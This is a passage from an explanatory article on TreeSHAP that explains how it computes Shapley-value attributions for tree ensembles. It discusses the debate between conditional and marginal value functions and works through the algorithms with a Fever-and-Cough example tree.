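# Why TreeSHAP explanations of tree ensembles are biased when features are dependent

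## What is TreeSHAP meant to do?

TreeSHAP is an algorithm that explains individual predictions of tree ensembles, which are machine-learning models such as random forests and gradient-boosted trees. It takes a trained model and one case, such as a patient, and returns a number for each feature (an input variable like age or the presence of a fever). The numbers add up to the difference between the model's output for that patient and its average output. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) introduced the algorithm. SHAP stands for "SHapley Additive exPlanations". The numbers are Shapley values, which come from a rule in game theory for dividing a joint gain among the players who produced it.

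Demand for such explanations comes largely from finance and medicine, where tree ensembles are common. For example, *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (Filom et al., 2023) points out that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires US lenders to tell rejected applicants the main factors behind the decision. A lender that chooses those factors by their attributions needs at least the ranking of the largest attributions to be right.

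### Trees and ensembles

A decision tree makes a prediction by putting a case through a series of tests. Each internal node compares one feature with a threshold and sends the case left or right, until the case reaches a leaf. The number stored in the leaf is the prediction.

Lundberg and his co-authors illustrate this with a small tree that predicts the risk of a disease from two yes-or-no features, Fever and Cough. The first node tests for Fever, and patients without it get a risk of 0. Patients with Fever reach a second node, which tests for Cough. Those who cough get a risk of 80, and the others get 0. (The original drawing also has a Cough test on the no-Fever side, but both of its leaves are 0 after rounding, so leaving it out changes no prediction.) The patient whose prediction needs explaining has both symptoms, so the tree predicts a risk of 80.

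The same tree is also a map of the input space. Put Fever on the horizontal axis and Cough on the vertical, code "no" as 0 and "yes" as 1, and place both thresholds at 0.5. The first test cuts the square down the middle, and the second cuts only the right half, crosswise. Three rectangles result, one per leaf, and the prediction is constant on each: 0 on the left half, 0 on the lower right quarter, 80 on the upper right quarter. With more features the rectangles become boxes in more dimensions, but the form of the function stays the same:

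$$f(x) = c_1 \mathbb{1}[x \in R_1] + \dots + c_L \mathbb{1}[x \in R_L]$$

Here $R_1, \dots, R_L$ are the boxes, $c_1, \dots, c_L$ are the leaf values, and each indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the case lies in its box and 0 otherwise.

Finding the best possible tree for a dataset is NP-complete, which in practice puts it out of reach for all but small problems. Learning algorithms are therefore greedy, as scikit-learn's *Decision Trees*, the guide to a standard Python library, explains. At each node the learner tries the available features and thresholds, keeps the split that most improves the fit at that node, and then repeats the search on each half without revisiting the earlier choice. For a split $\theta$ that sends $n_{\text{left}}$ of a node's $n$ training examples to the left and $n_{\text{right}}$ to the right, the learner minimises

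$$G(\theta) = \frac{n_{\text{left}}}{n} H(\text{left}) + \frac{n_{\text{right}}}{n} H(\text{right})$$

where $H$ measures how mixed the outcomes on one side are. In regression $H$ is usually the variance of the outcomes, and the value of a leaf is then their mean.

Suppose the training data contain 400 patients, 100 with each combination of symptoms, and their recorded risks equal the tree's predictions. The variance of the risk is 1,200 before any split. Splitting on Fever reduces $G$ to 800, because the variance is 0 among patients without Fever and 1,600 among those with it. Splitting on Cough also gives 800. Fever is at the root only because the tie was broken in its favor, and a few different patients in the sample could have put Cough there instead. The scikit-learn guide warns more generally that small variations in the data can produce a completely different tree.

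A node's cover is the number of training examples that reach it. In the sample of 400, the root has a cover of 400, the Cough node has 200 and the leaf with value 80 has 100. A branch's cover ratio is the child's cover divided by the parent's. The branch from the root to the Cough node has a ratio of 1/2, the share of all patients who have Fever. The branch from there to the leaf with value 80 also has a ratio of 1/2, the share of patients with Fever who also have Cough. Tree libraries commonly store the cover counts in the fitted model, so they remain available after the training data are gone.

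A single tree is rarely accurate enough for practical use. Breiman (2001), in *Random Forests*, combined many trees, growing each with its own random ingredients and choosing every split from a random selection of features. For a numerical outcome, the forest's prediction is the average over its trees. Gradient boosting builds trees in sequence instead, fitting each new one to the errors that the earlier ones have left. XGBoost's *Introduction to Boosted Trees*, the guide to one of the main boosting libraries, makes the useful observation that forests and boosted trees are the same kind of model and differ only in training. Both have the form

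$$f(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} f_k(x)$$

with one term per tree (in an average, each term carries a factor of $1/K$). Shapley values of a sum are the sums of the Shapley values, so TreeSHAP can explain each tree separately and add up the results. A single tree is therefore enough to see how the algorithm works and where it goes wrong.

### Shapley values

Lloyd Shapley devised the Shapley value in 1951 for games in which players gain by cooperating. *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (Shapley, 1967) describes it as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a company whose daily profit depends on which employees come to work. An employee's Shapley value is the amount by which profit rises when that employee joins a group of coworkers,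 taken as a weighted average over all possible groups.

In an explanation of a model, the features take the place of the employees. A coalition $S$ is a set of features whose values count as known, while all the others count as unknown. The value function $v(S)$ gives the model's expected output when only the features in $S$ are known. For a model with a set $N$ of $M$ features, the Shapley value of feature $i$ is

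$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The bracket is the change in expected output when feature $i$ becomes known after the features in $S$. The fraction in front is the share of all $M!$ orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$, because the features before $i$ can be arranged in $|S|!$ ways and those after it in $(M-|S|-1)!$ ways. So $\phi_i$ is the average contribution of feature $i$ over all $M!$ orders.

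Take the patient with both symptoms, and let Fever and Cough be independent, each present in half of all patients. With nothing known, the chance that both are present is 1/4, so $v(\varnothing) = 80/4 = 20$. Once Fever is known to be present, only Cough is open, and $v(\text{Fever}) = 80/2 = 40$. By the same reasoning $v(\text{Cough}) = 40$. With both known, the expected output is the prediction itself, 80. Two features can become known in two orders:

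| Order | Fever adds | Cough adds |
|---|---|---|
| Fever, then Cough | 40 − 20 = 20 | 80 − 40 = 40 |
| Cough, then Fever | 80 − 40 = 40 | 40 − 20 = 20 |
| Average | 30 | 30 |

Each feature receives 30 points, which together account for the whole rise from 20 to 80. To check whether this division matches intuition, Lundberg and colleagues showed the tree to 34 people recruited online and asked them to split the 60 points. The most common answer was equal shares. This is modest support for the division, since the tree is about as symmetrical as possible.

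Shapley values average over orders, unlike an earlier heuristic by Ando Saabas, which follows the patient's path down the tree and credits each feature with the change in expected output at its own split. On the Fever and Cough tree, this heuristic reproduces only the first row of the table, 20 for Fever and 40 for Cough. Consider a second model in which Cough also adds 10 to the risk whether or not the patient has Fever. Cough now matters more, so the learner splits on it first. The patient's prediction becomes 90 and the average output 25. Saabas's method lowers Cough's credit from 40 to 25, although Cough has more influence than before. The Shapley value of Cough rises from 30 to 35, and that of Fever stays at 30.

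Lundberg and his co-authors use "consistency" to mean that a change that gives a feature more impact on the model must never lower its attribution. "Monotonicity axiom" is a less confusing name, because "consistency" already has another meaning in statistics. Shapley values satisfy this axiom. They are also the only division rule that is linear, gives interchangeable players equal shares, gives nothing to a player who never changes the total, and distributes exactly the whole gain. These guarantees concern only how the gain is divided, so they hold for any function $v$, even one with the wrong values.

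A model does not define a value function by itself. It can produce an output only when every feature has a value, so to compute $v(\text{Fever})$ we have to decide which values of Cough to average over. The two usual choices, conditional and marginal, give the same answer when the features are independent, which is why we did not have to choose between them in the calculation above.

### Dependence, bias and consistency

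Two features are independent if learning the value of one doesn't change the distribution of the other. Fever and Cough are independent in the sample of 400, because half of all patients cough and half of those with Fever do too. They would be dependent if four in five patients with Fever coughed and only one in five of the rest did.

Features can be dependent without being correlated, because correlation measures only linear association. Suppose one feature is the deviation of a patient's temperature from normal, distributed symmetrically around zero, and another is the absolute value of that deviation. The first determines the second, yet their correlation is zero. Three features can also be dependent when every pair is independent. If two features record independent fair coin flips and a third is 1 exactly when the flips differ, the third is independent of each flip but determined by the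 two together. The SHAP software library's documentation includes such cases when it refers to "correlated (or otherwise dependent)" features.

An estimate can miss its target because of random error or bias. Suppose a method estimates the Fever patient's value of 30 from ten randomly drawn orders, returning 28 on one run and 32 on the next. This variation is random error, which averages out over many runs and shrinks as each run uses more orders. Bias is a systematic gap between the estimate and the target. A method whose results average 25 has a bias of −5, even if it returns 25 every time.

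An estimate is statistically consistent if it converges to its target as the data grow. A biased estimate can still be consistent. For example, computing a sample's variance by dividing by $n$ gives an estimate that is too low on average by a factor of $(n-1)/n$, but this factor approaches 1 as $n$ grows, so the bias vanishes. Bias and consistency are both defined relative to a target, so the same number can be right for one quantity and biased for another.

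Chen and colleagues, who include two of TreeSHAP's three original authors, describe the original version of the algorithm as a "biased, variance-free" estimator of conditional Shapley values, in which unknown features follow their distribution given the known ones. "Variance-free" means that the same fitted model and the same patient always yield the same numbers, not that they are accurate. Retraining can still change the numbers, since a new sample can produce a different tree with different counts.

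### The problem

Computing Shapley values directly from the formula requires $v(S)$ for all $2^M$ coalitions, or about $10^{30}$ for 100 features. For an ensemble of $T$ trees, each with at most $L$ leaves and depth $D$, Lundberg and colleagues reduced the running time from the order of $TL2^M$ to the order of $TLD^2$, which no longer grows exponentially with the number of features. An explanation for a model with 1,000 trees of depth 10 and 100 features took 0.08 seconds.

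TreeSHAP achieves this speed by taking a shortcut. The 2018 paper defines the quantity to compute as the model's expected output given the known features. The algorithm instead follows the tree and, wherever a node tests an unknown feature, weights the two branches by their cover ratios. Apart from sampling error, the result is exact in special cases, such as when features are independent, but wrong in general. *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (2020) gives a small counterexample to the claim that the algorithm computes the conditional expectation, and *Shapley Computations Using Surrogate Model-Based Trees* (2022) attributes the error to an implicit assumption that the features a tree splits on are independent of the remaining ones. Filom and colleagues add that the algorithm does not in general yield marginal Shapley values either. A later variant, interventional TreeSHAP, does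 estimate those, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of explanation methods, treats it as common knowledge that the two variants disagree when features are correlated. The SHAP library still uses the original variant by default when the user supplies no separate data to average over.

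## What value should a model have when some features are unknown?

Real features are seldom independent. Patients with one symptom of an infection tend to have others, so the average over an unknown Cough depends on whether we take its values from all patients or only from those who have Fever, like the patient in question.

### Two ways to average

The conditional value function counts only the cases that match the known features:

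$$v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S] = \int f(x_S, x_{\text{rest}})\; p(x_{\text{rest}} \mid x_S)\; dx_{\text{rest}}$$

The marginal value function holds the known features at their values and takes the rest from the whole population:

$$v_{\text{marg}}(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(x_S, X_{\text{rest}})] = \int f(x_S, x_{\text{rest}})\; p(x_{\text{rest}})\; dx_{\text{rest}}$$

For yes-or-no features, sums replace the integrals. Many papers call the first function "observational" or "on-manifold" and the second "interventional" or "off-manifold". The manifold is the region of inputs that actually occur.

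The formulas differ only in the density $p$. If the known features are independent of the unknown ones, $p(x_{\text{rest}} \mid x_S)$ equals $p(x_{\text{rest}})$ and the two integrals are the same. When all features are mutually independent (pairwise independence is not enough), this holds for every coalition, so the Shapley values are also the same. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) state this result as a lemma in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*.

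For particular models, the two functions can agree even when features are dependent, although *Local Additive Feature Attribution* states that they agree "only" under mutual independence. Suppose two features take the value pairs (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) equally often. The features are dependent, but each averages 0 whatever the other's value, so the two functions agree for a model that adds the features together.

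The marginal function breaks only the link between known and unknown features, since it still draws all the unknown values from the same patient. Drawing each unknown feature separately gives a third quantity. Sundararajan and Najmi show this with two binary features that always agree and are each 1 half the time. The features' product averages 0.5 over real cases and 0.25 over separate draws.

### A model that never uses Fever

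Suppose a model predicts a risk of 80 for patients with Cough and 0 for everyone else, so that Fever plays no part in it. Each symptom is present in half of all patients, and the two agree (both present or both absent) with probability 0.9. Out of 400 patients, 180 would have both symptoms, 180 neither, 20 only Fever and 20 only Cough. For a patient with both, the value functions are:

| Known features | Conditional $v(S)$ | Marginal $v(S)$ |
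|---|---|---|
| None | 80 × 0.5 = 40 | 80 × 0.5 = 40 |
| Fever | 80 × 0.9 = 72 | 80 × 0.5 = 40 |
| Cough | 80 | 80 |
| Fever and Cough | 80 | 80 |

Only the second row differs. Nine in ten patients with Fever also cough, so learning of the Fever raises the conditional expectation to 72. The marginal function goes on averaging over everybody's coughs and stays at 40. The conditional Shapley values are

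$$\phi_{\text{Fever}} = \tfrac12[(72-40)+(80-80)] = 16, \qquad \phi_{\text{Cough}} = \tfrac12[(80-40)+(80-72)] = 24$$

and the marginal ones are

$$\phi_{\text{Fever}} = \tfrac12[(40-40)+(80-80)] = 0, \qquad \phi_{\text{Cough}} = \tfrac12[(80-40)+(80-40)] = 40$$

Both pairs add up to 40, the distance from the average output to the prediction, so we cannot identify which pair we have by checking the sum. If the symptoms agree with probability $a$, Fever's conditional value is $40a - 20$. This is 0 when the symptoms are independent and rises to 20 when they always agree, and Fever and Cough then get equal credit.

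### The case for conditional values

The conditional function came first in the SHAP literature. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) defined SHAP values as the Shapley values of the conditional expectation. They derived the marginal formula only as an approximation, by assuming that features are independent.

A statistical argument supports defining $v(S)$ as the conditional expectation. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, want $v(S)$ to be as close to the model's output for this case as the known features allow, and the conditional expectation is the guess with the smallest expected squared error. If we know only a patient's Fever value, the conditional guess of 72 has an expected squared error of 576, compared with 1,600 for the marginal guess of 40.

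Aas and colleagues warn that explanations which assume independence can be very wrong, even for a linear model. They compared conditional and marginal estimates on a model of mortgage default with 28 features, which they sorted into twelve groups. For one customer, the group that raised the predicted risk most according to the conditional estimates lowered it most according to the marginal ones. The true conditional values are unknown for real data like these, so the example shows how far the two can differ but not how accurate the estimates were.

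The best-known objection to marginal values is that they rely on impossible inputs. Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, gives the example of a model that uses a person's age and whether they hold a driving licence. To find the marginal value of a child's age, we must run the model on children with licences. The training data contain no such children, so the model's output for them was not checked during training. *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?* (2026) raises the same objection for malware detection, where a program file's features depend heavily on each other. It argues that marginal values are computed from hybrids of the explained file and other files, and so describe the classifier in regions where it has learned nothing.

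*Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) shows that splicing together features from different data points can spoil an explanation even when the model is perfectly accurate. The experiment used 10,000 generated data points with 20 features. In 99% of the points, all features were noisy readings of the same hidden value, 0 or 1. In the remaining 1%, the first five features took the opposite value from the other fifteen. An isolation forest, a tree ensemble that detects outliers, found all of these outliers. A correct explanation of an outlier should therefore give its five largest values to the first five features. Marginal values failed this test for a quarter of the outliers at the lowest noise level and for two-thirds at the highest, while conditional values failed far less often. Marginal values failed because the splicing produced new outliers,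 which the forest also flagged.

Frye and colleagues also point out that two models that make the same predictions on all real data always get the same conditional values, but can get different marginal ones. *Error Analysis of Shapley Value-Based Model Explanations* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple example. Let $X_1 = 2X_2$, as when two columns record the same price in different currencies, and let both have mean 0. The models $10x_1 + x_2$ and $x_1 + 19x_2$ then both equal $21x_2$ in every possible case. For the input (2, 1), the marginal values are 20 and 1 under the first model and 2 and 19 under the second, while the conditional values are 10.5 and 10.5 under both.

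A defender of marginal values can answer that the two models are different functions, because if a clerk mistypes the second price as 0, the first returns 20 and the second returns 2. Both value functions satisfy implementation invariance, which requires that models with identical outputs for every input receive identical explanations. The disagreement is about whether "every input" should include inputs that never occur.

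### The case for marginal values

Sundararajan and Najmi's Dummy axiom requires an attribution of zero for any feature the model does not use, meaning that changing the feature never changes the output, whatever the other features are. Fever's 16 points violate this axiom. Sundararajan and Najmi found the same problem in practice with a linear model of diabetes progression. It used only three of its ten features, but the other seven received non-zero conditional values.

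This is consistent with the guarantees of the Shapley value, which apply to the game $v$, not to the model $f$. In the conditional game, Fever changes the total from 40 to 72 because it carries information about Cough.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, give a causal reason for preferring the marginal function. They separate the patient's real symptoms from the values that someone enters into the program. In the real world, the symptoms may cause each other or share a cause. Inside the program, the entered values are the only causes of the output, and changing one entry leaves the others as they were. Entering "yes" for Fever does not give anybody a cough. In the notation of causal inference, where $do(\cdot)$ means setting a variable from outside and not merely observing it,

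$$\mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)] = \mathbb{E}[f(x_S, X_{\text{rest}})]$$

The right-hand side is the marginal value function. On this view, Lundberg and Lee's approximation was the correct quantity, and it is a mistake to try to improve it by estimating conditional expectations more accurately. Janzing and colleagues give the example of two binary features that always agree and a model that returns one of them, which is the Fever and Cough example with $a = 1$. The unused feature gets half the credit under the conditional value function and none under the marginal one.

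They also ran simulations with linear models, in which marginal values came much closer to the "true" attributions. This adds little to the argument, because they took a feature's true attribution to be its coefficient times its distance from its mean, which for a linear model is the marginal Shapley value by definition.

Sundararajan and Najmi also object that conditional values are extremely sensitive to sparse data. If every feature value in a dataset is unique, each case matches only itself, and all features get equal credit whatever the model does. This is a serious problem in practice, but it comes from estimating the conditional distribution by exact matches rather than from conditional values themselves. Zhao and colleagues call it an estimation error that can give half the credit to an irrelevant feature whose true conditional value is 0.

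The other criticism is that conditional values are not linear, so the values for a sum of trees would not equal the sum of the values for each tree. Their example adds a function of $y$ alone to a function of $x$ alone, and treats each as a game with one player. If both features are players in the games for the two functions and for their sum, linearity holds: the value of $y$ is 11.25 for the first function, 2 for the second, and 13.25 for their sum. Explaining an ensemble tree by tree is therefore valid for both value functions, provided that under the conditional one each tree's game includes the features the tree does not use.

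Supporters of conditional values reject the Dummy axiom. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) proposes a version of the axiom in which a feature must get zero credit only if neither the model nor the data distribution varies with it. Fever does not meet that condition, so it may receive credit.

The disagreement matters most when the unused feature is sensitive. Sundararajan and Najmi imagine an auditor who requires that a model not use a certain feature. The model doesn't use it, but conditional values give it credit anyway, so the auditor wrongly concludes that the model does. Frye and colleagues describe the opposite failure. They trained a neural network on census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then fine-tuned it with a penalty for depending on sex. The new model made the same predictions as the old one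 for 98.5% of the data, but the marginal value of sex, aggregated over the dataset, fell to zero. An auditor who relied on marginal values would therefore have cleared a model that treated people almost exactly as before. Conditional values were similar for both models.

The first auditor wants to know whether editing the entry for sex would change the model's output, while the second wants to know whether the output varies with sex among real people, whether directly or through other features.

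### Choosing by purpose

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) recommend, as a compromise, marginal values for explaining a particular model ("true to the model") and conditional values for using a model to learn about the world ("true to the data"). They test each recommendation on a linear model.

For the first half, they trained a logistic regression to predict loan default. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, replaced up to ten of them with their means, one at a time in that order, and recorded how fast the predicted risk fell. It fell much faster when they ranked the features by marginal Shapley values. But the test was bound to favor marginal values, because in a linear model a feature's marginal value is exactly the change in the log odds from setting that feature to its mean.

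For the second half, they took gene measurements from leukemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They then fitted a lasso, a regression that tends to pick one feature from a correlated group and drop the others. Ranking genes by conditional value recovered more of the 40, because a relevant gene that the lasso had dropped could still receive credit through its correlated neighbors, which Dummy would have ruled out. Marginal values also recovered more of the genes when an elastic net, which shares weight among correlated features, replaced the lasso. The elastic net took seconds to fit, while the conditional calculation took six hours. So even when the purpose is scientific discovery, that alone does not determine which value function to use.

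Chen and colleagues also found that conditional values depend on which features the explanation includes. They trained a model to predict five-year mortality from four features, leaving out body mass index. When they added body mass index to the explanation, it received credit and the other features received less, although the model had not changed. They suggest this could help detect whether a model relies on proxies for an excluded sensitive feature, but concede that ordinary correlation analysis can do that too.

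Critics object to both halves of the compromise. Rozenfeld argues that conditional values are unsound for any purpose because they treat correlation as causation. In the Fever and Cough example, if Fever becomes known first, it gets 32 points and Cough gets 8, as if Fever caused Cough. If Cough becomes known first, it gets 40 and Fever gets 0, as if Cough caused Fever. The conditional Shapley values of 16 and 24 average these two results, which imply incompatible causal claims that may both be false. The objection is strong if readers interpret the values as causal effects, as many will. It is weaker if the values only measure how much each feature helps to guess the output, which is how Aas and her co-authors justify them.

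Frye and colleagues deny that marginal values are reliably true to the model. They argue that running a model on spliced inputs is not a controlled study of how it works, because its behavior outside the training data may be arbitrary. Rozenfeld regards this as a practical problem of sparse data and poor extrapolation that one can at least partly fix, rather than a flaw in the definition of marginal values.

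Grouping dependent features avoids part of the dispute. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* mentions grouping as a way to connect the two approaches. If Fever and Cough count as a single player, that player gets 40 points under both value functions. However, the explanation then no longer distinguishes between the two symptoms, and the functions agree in general only if the groups are independent of each other.

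### Causal Shapley values

Neither value function reflects what would happen if someone changed a feature in the real world. A rejected applicant who finds a better-paid job may also change their savings and debts, whereas the marginal function changes the income entry alone. Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, therefore apply the $do$ operator to the patient and not to the program's inputs:

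$$v_{\text{causal}}(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)]$$

The formula looks like the one from Janzing and his co-authors, but here the intervention may change the other features. The values therefore depend on what causes what. If Fever causes Cough and nothing else links them, giving a patient Fever raises the chance of Cough to 0.9, so $v(\text{Fever})$ is 72 and the causal values are 16 and 24, like the conditional ones. If Cough causes Fever, or an infection causes both, giving a patient Fever does not affect Cough, so $v(\text{Fever})$ is 40 and the causal values are 0 and 40, like the marginal ones. The data are the same in all three situations, so we cannot tell from them alone which values are right.

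Heskes and colleagues criticize both older approaches on these grounds. Marginal values show only direct effects. If a model predicts bike rentals from temperature alone, marginal values give the same explanation for a 13-degree day in fall and in winter, although such a day is cold for fall and warm for winter. Conditional values take the season into account, but they are the same whether season affects temperature or temperature affects season. Causal values avoid both problems but require at least partial causal knowledge, which users of a tree ensemble often lack.

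*RelShap* (2026) uses a case where the direction of dependence is known because one feature is a function of another. The value of the root feature then determines the value of the derived one. In a linear model with two such features, half of the derived feature's marginal credit moves to the root.

### Which target?

Recent papers do not agree on which value to use. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls the conditional formulation standard and leaves the marginal one aside. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) also works with conditional values, but describes the marginal function as the default in recent releases of TreeSHAP, which is true when the user supplies a background sample. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), an audit of Shapley methods with human analysts, the analysts gave the highest clarity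 ratings to a variant that draws each unknown feature separately, although it produces even more unrealistic inputs than the marginal function.

*FADO* (2026), which concerns causal explanations, argues that both kinds of value can be faithful to their own targets and still not measure a feature's causal effect. In its experiments, path-dependent TreeSHAP, interventional TreeSHAP and a third SHAP method agreed closely, and all three gave substantial credit to a decoy feature that leaked information about the outcome but had no effect on it.

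Labels can also hide which value function an author means. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) considers both value functions useful but calls path-dependent TreeSHAP the "observational" estimation, although the algorithm generally does not compute the observational values it was meant to. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends that every study state its value function, since the question of which of two explanations is correct usually has no answer until someone specifies what they should measure.

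Bias also depends on the choice of target. If a method gives Fever 10 points in the example above, its error is −6 against the conditional target and +10 against the marginal one. For a tree whose only split is on Cough, path-dependent TreeSHAP returns 0 for Fever and 40 for Cough. These are exactly the marginal Shapley values, but each differs from the conditional value by 16 points.

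## How does path-dependent TreeSHAP compute its numbers?

Path-dependent TreeSHAP uses only the tree's tests, leaf values and covers, so it gives Fever no credit in a tree that splits only on Cough. Saabas's older method uses the same information. It was the only tree-specific method for explaining single predictions that Lundberg and colleagues knew of when they wrote their 2018 paper, and they designed TreeSHAP to correct its faults.

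### Saabas's method

Saabas's method credits each feature with the change in expected output at its split. It takes the expected output at a node to be the mean of the leaf values below it, weighted by cover. Along the patient's path in the Fever and Cough tree, these means are 20, 40 and 80, so the credits are 20 and 40. The credits always add up to the difference between the prediction and the average output, and the method computes them in a single pass down the tree.

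Lundberg and colleagues call this tree Model A and use Model B for the one in which Cough adds a further 10 to the risk. Cough's credit is lower in Model B because that tree tests Cough first, not because of the extra 10 points. The averages along the path are 25, 50 and 90, so Cough receives 25. If Fever had stayed at the root, the averages would have been 25, 45 and 90, and Cough would have received 45. Both versions of Model B compute the same function but give Cough different credit, so the method violates implementation invariance as well as the monotonicity axiom.

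Saabas's method considers only one order, the one in which the path tests the features. When a high prediction requires several conditions, the feature tested last gets most of the credit because it completes the combination. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) demonstrated this with trees that require every one of several conditions to hold. Suppose a tree predicts a risk of 80 for patients with all five of a set of independent symptoms, each present in half of all patients, and 0 for everyone else. For a patient with all five, Saabas's method gives the symptoms 2.5, 5, 10, 20 and 40 points from the root down, although they have identical roles in the model. Their Shapley values are 15.5 each.

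Ensembles reduce the problem because different trees test the features in different orders. If half the trees tested Fever first and the other half Cough, each feature's credit would average 30. According to the 2019 paper, Saabas's values converge to the SHAP values for an infinite ensemble of random, fully grown trees on yes-or-no features. Real ensembles are finite, however, and greedy learners do not order their tests at random.

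ELI5, a Python library for inspecting models, still uses Saabas's method to explain XGBoost predictions. The SHAP library also runs it when the user sets `approximate=True`, but its documentation warns that the result puts too much weight on the lower splits.

### Computing v(S) for one coalition

Averaging over all orders requires $v(S)$ for coalitions such as Cough alone, where a feature further down the tree is known and one above it is not. No node supplies this value directly. The Cough node holds only patients with Fever, since the tree tests Fever first. Lundberg and colleagues therefore estimate $v(S)$ by walking through the tree, in a procedure they call Algorithm 1. It carries a node and a weight $w$, and starts at the root with $w = 1$:

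1. At a leaf, return $w$ times the value of the leaf.
2. At a node that tests a known feature, go to the child on the case's side and leave $w$ unchanged.
3. At a node that tests an unknown feature, go to both children, multiply $w$ by the cover ratio of each branch, and add the two results.

Suppose the patient has both symptoms but only Cough is known. The root tests Fever, which is unknown, so the procedure takes both branches with a weight of 1/2 each. The left branch ends in a leaf with value 0. The right branch leads to the Cough node, and because the patient coughs, the procedure continues to the leaf with value 80. It returns 80 × 1/2 = 40. The same steps give 20 when nothing is known, 40 when only Fever is known and 80 when both are. The two Shapley values of 30 come from these four values.

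Lundberg and colleagues describe $w$ as the proportion of the training samples matching the known features that fall into each leaf. This description is correct for this sample, where 100 of the 200 patients who cough are in the leaf with value 80. But the procedure took its 1/2 from the root, where it is the share of all 400 patients who have a fever. The share among the 200 who cough is also 1/2 because the symptoms are independent in this sample.

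To get Shapley values this way, we would have to repeat the walk for every coalition and every tree, which would take time on the order of $TL2^M$ for $T$ trees with up to $L$ leaves and $M$ features.

### One term per leaf

The result of the walk is a sum with one term for each leaf $\ell$:

$$v(S) = \sum_{\ell} c_\ell \prod_{\substack{e \in P_\ell \\ \text{feature}(e) \in S}} \mathbb{1}[x \text{ satisfies } e] \prod_{\substack{e \in P_\ell \\ \text{feature}(e) \notin S}} r_e$$

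Here $c_\ell$ is the value of the leaf, $P_\ell$ is the set of branches on the path from the root to it, and $r_e$ is the cover ratio of branch $e$. The first product is 1 if the case satisfies every condition on a known feature along the path, and 0 otherwise. The second is the product of the cover ratios of all branches on the path that test unknown features.

A rearrangement makes the sum easier to work with. Mohammadi, Reznikov and colleagues (2026), in *QuadraSHAP*, a method for computing Shapley values of models with this kind of product structure, begin from the case in which nothing is known. The cover ratios along a path then multiply to $n_\ell/n$, the leaf's cover divided by the root's. Each feature that becomes known changes this weight by a fixed factor:

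$$v(S) = \sum_{\ell} c_\ell \, \frac{n_\ell}{n} \prod_{j \in S} q_{j,\ell}$$

The factor $q_{j,\ell}$ is 0 if the case fails any test on feature $j$ along the path. Otherwise it is 1 divided by the product of the cover ratios of the branches that test $j$. In the Fever and Cough tree, only one leaf has a nonzero value. Its starting term is 80 × 100/400 = 20, and both factors are 1/(1/2) = 2. Knowing one symptom doubles the term to 40, and knowing both raises it to 80.

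If a path does not test a feature, that feature's factor is 1, and learning its value does not change the leaf's contribution. A feature that no tree tests therefore receives an attribution of exactly 0, however closely it is related to the features that the trees do test. In a tree of maximum depth $D$, at most $D$ features matter for any one leaf, even if the model has thousands of features. A path of depth 10 leaves about a thousand coalitions to consider.

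The algorithm is fast because the formula also assumes that the factor for Cough is the same whether or not Fever is already known. A true conditional expectation doesn't require this, since learning of a cough may greatly change the probability of a leaf when nothing else is known but hardly change it once we know about the fever.

### Computing all coalitions at once

A thousand coalitions per leaf are still too many to list for an ensemble with a million leaves. Lundberg and colleagues avoid listing them with a second procedure, Algorithm 2, which works because a coalition's Shapley weight depends only on its size. For a path with ten features, the algorithm needs only the combined weight of all coalitions with no known features, of all those with one, and so on up to ten, which makes eleven numbers. It keeps these totals separate because coalitions of different sizes need different Shapley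 weights.

The algorithm computes these numbers as it descends the tree. For each feature on the path, it stores two fractions. The first, $z$, is used when the feature is unknown and equals the product of the cover ratios of the branches that test it. The second, $o$, is used when the feature is known and equals 1 if the case satisfies those branches and 0 if not. The algorithm also keeps a list $w_0, \dots, w_m$, where $w_k$ is the combined weight of the coalitions with $k$ known features out of the $m$ met so far.

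An operation called EXTEND adds a feature to the path. Written with $m$ as the number of features before the addition, it replaces the list by

$$w'_k = \frac{(m+1-k)\, z\, w_k + k\, o\, w_{k-1}}{m+2}$$

where any entry outside the old list counts as 0. A coalition of size $k$ can arise by leaving the new feature unknown in a coalition of size $k$, which gives the first term, or by adding it to a coalition of size $k-1$, which gives the second. The fractions build up the factorial weights of the Shapley formula step by step. UNWIND reverses EXTEND and takes a feature out of the path again. The order in which features went in does not matter, so UNWIND can remove any of them and not only the last.

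At a leaf, the algorithm removes each feature in turn, adds up the remaining list, and credits the feature with

$$c_\ell \,(o_i - z_i) \sum_k w_k$$

In Model B, for example, the first node tests Cough, and patients with Cough go on to a test for Fever. The leaf values are 0 without Cough, 10 with Cough alone and 90 with both symptoms. At both nodes, each branch has a cover ratio of 1/2.

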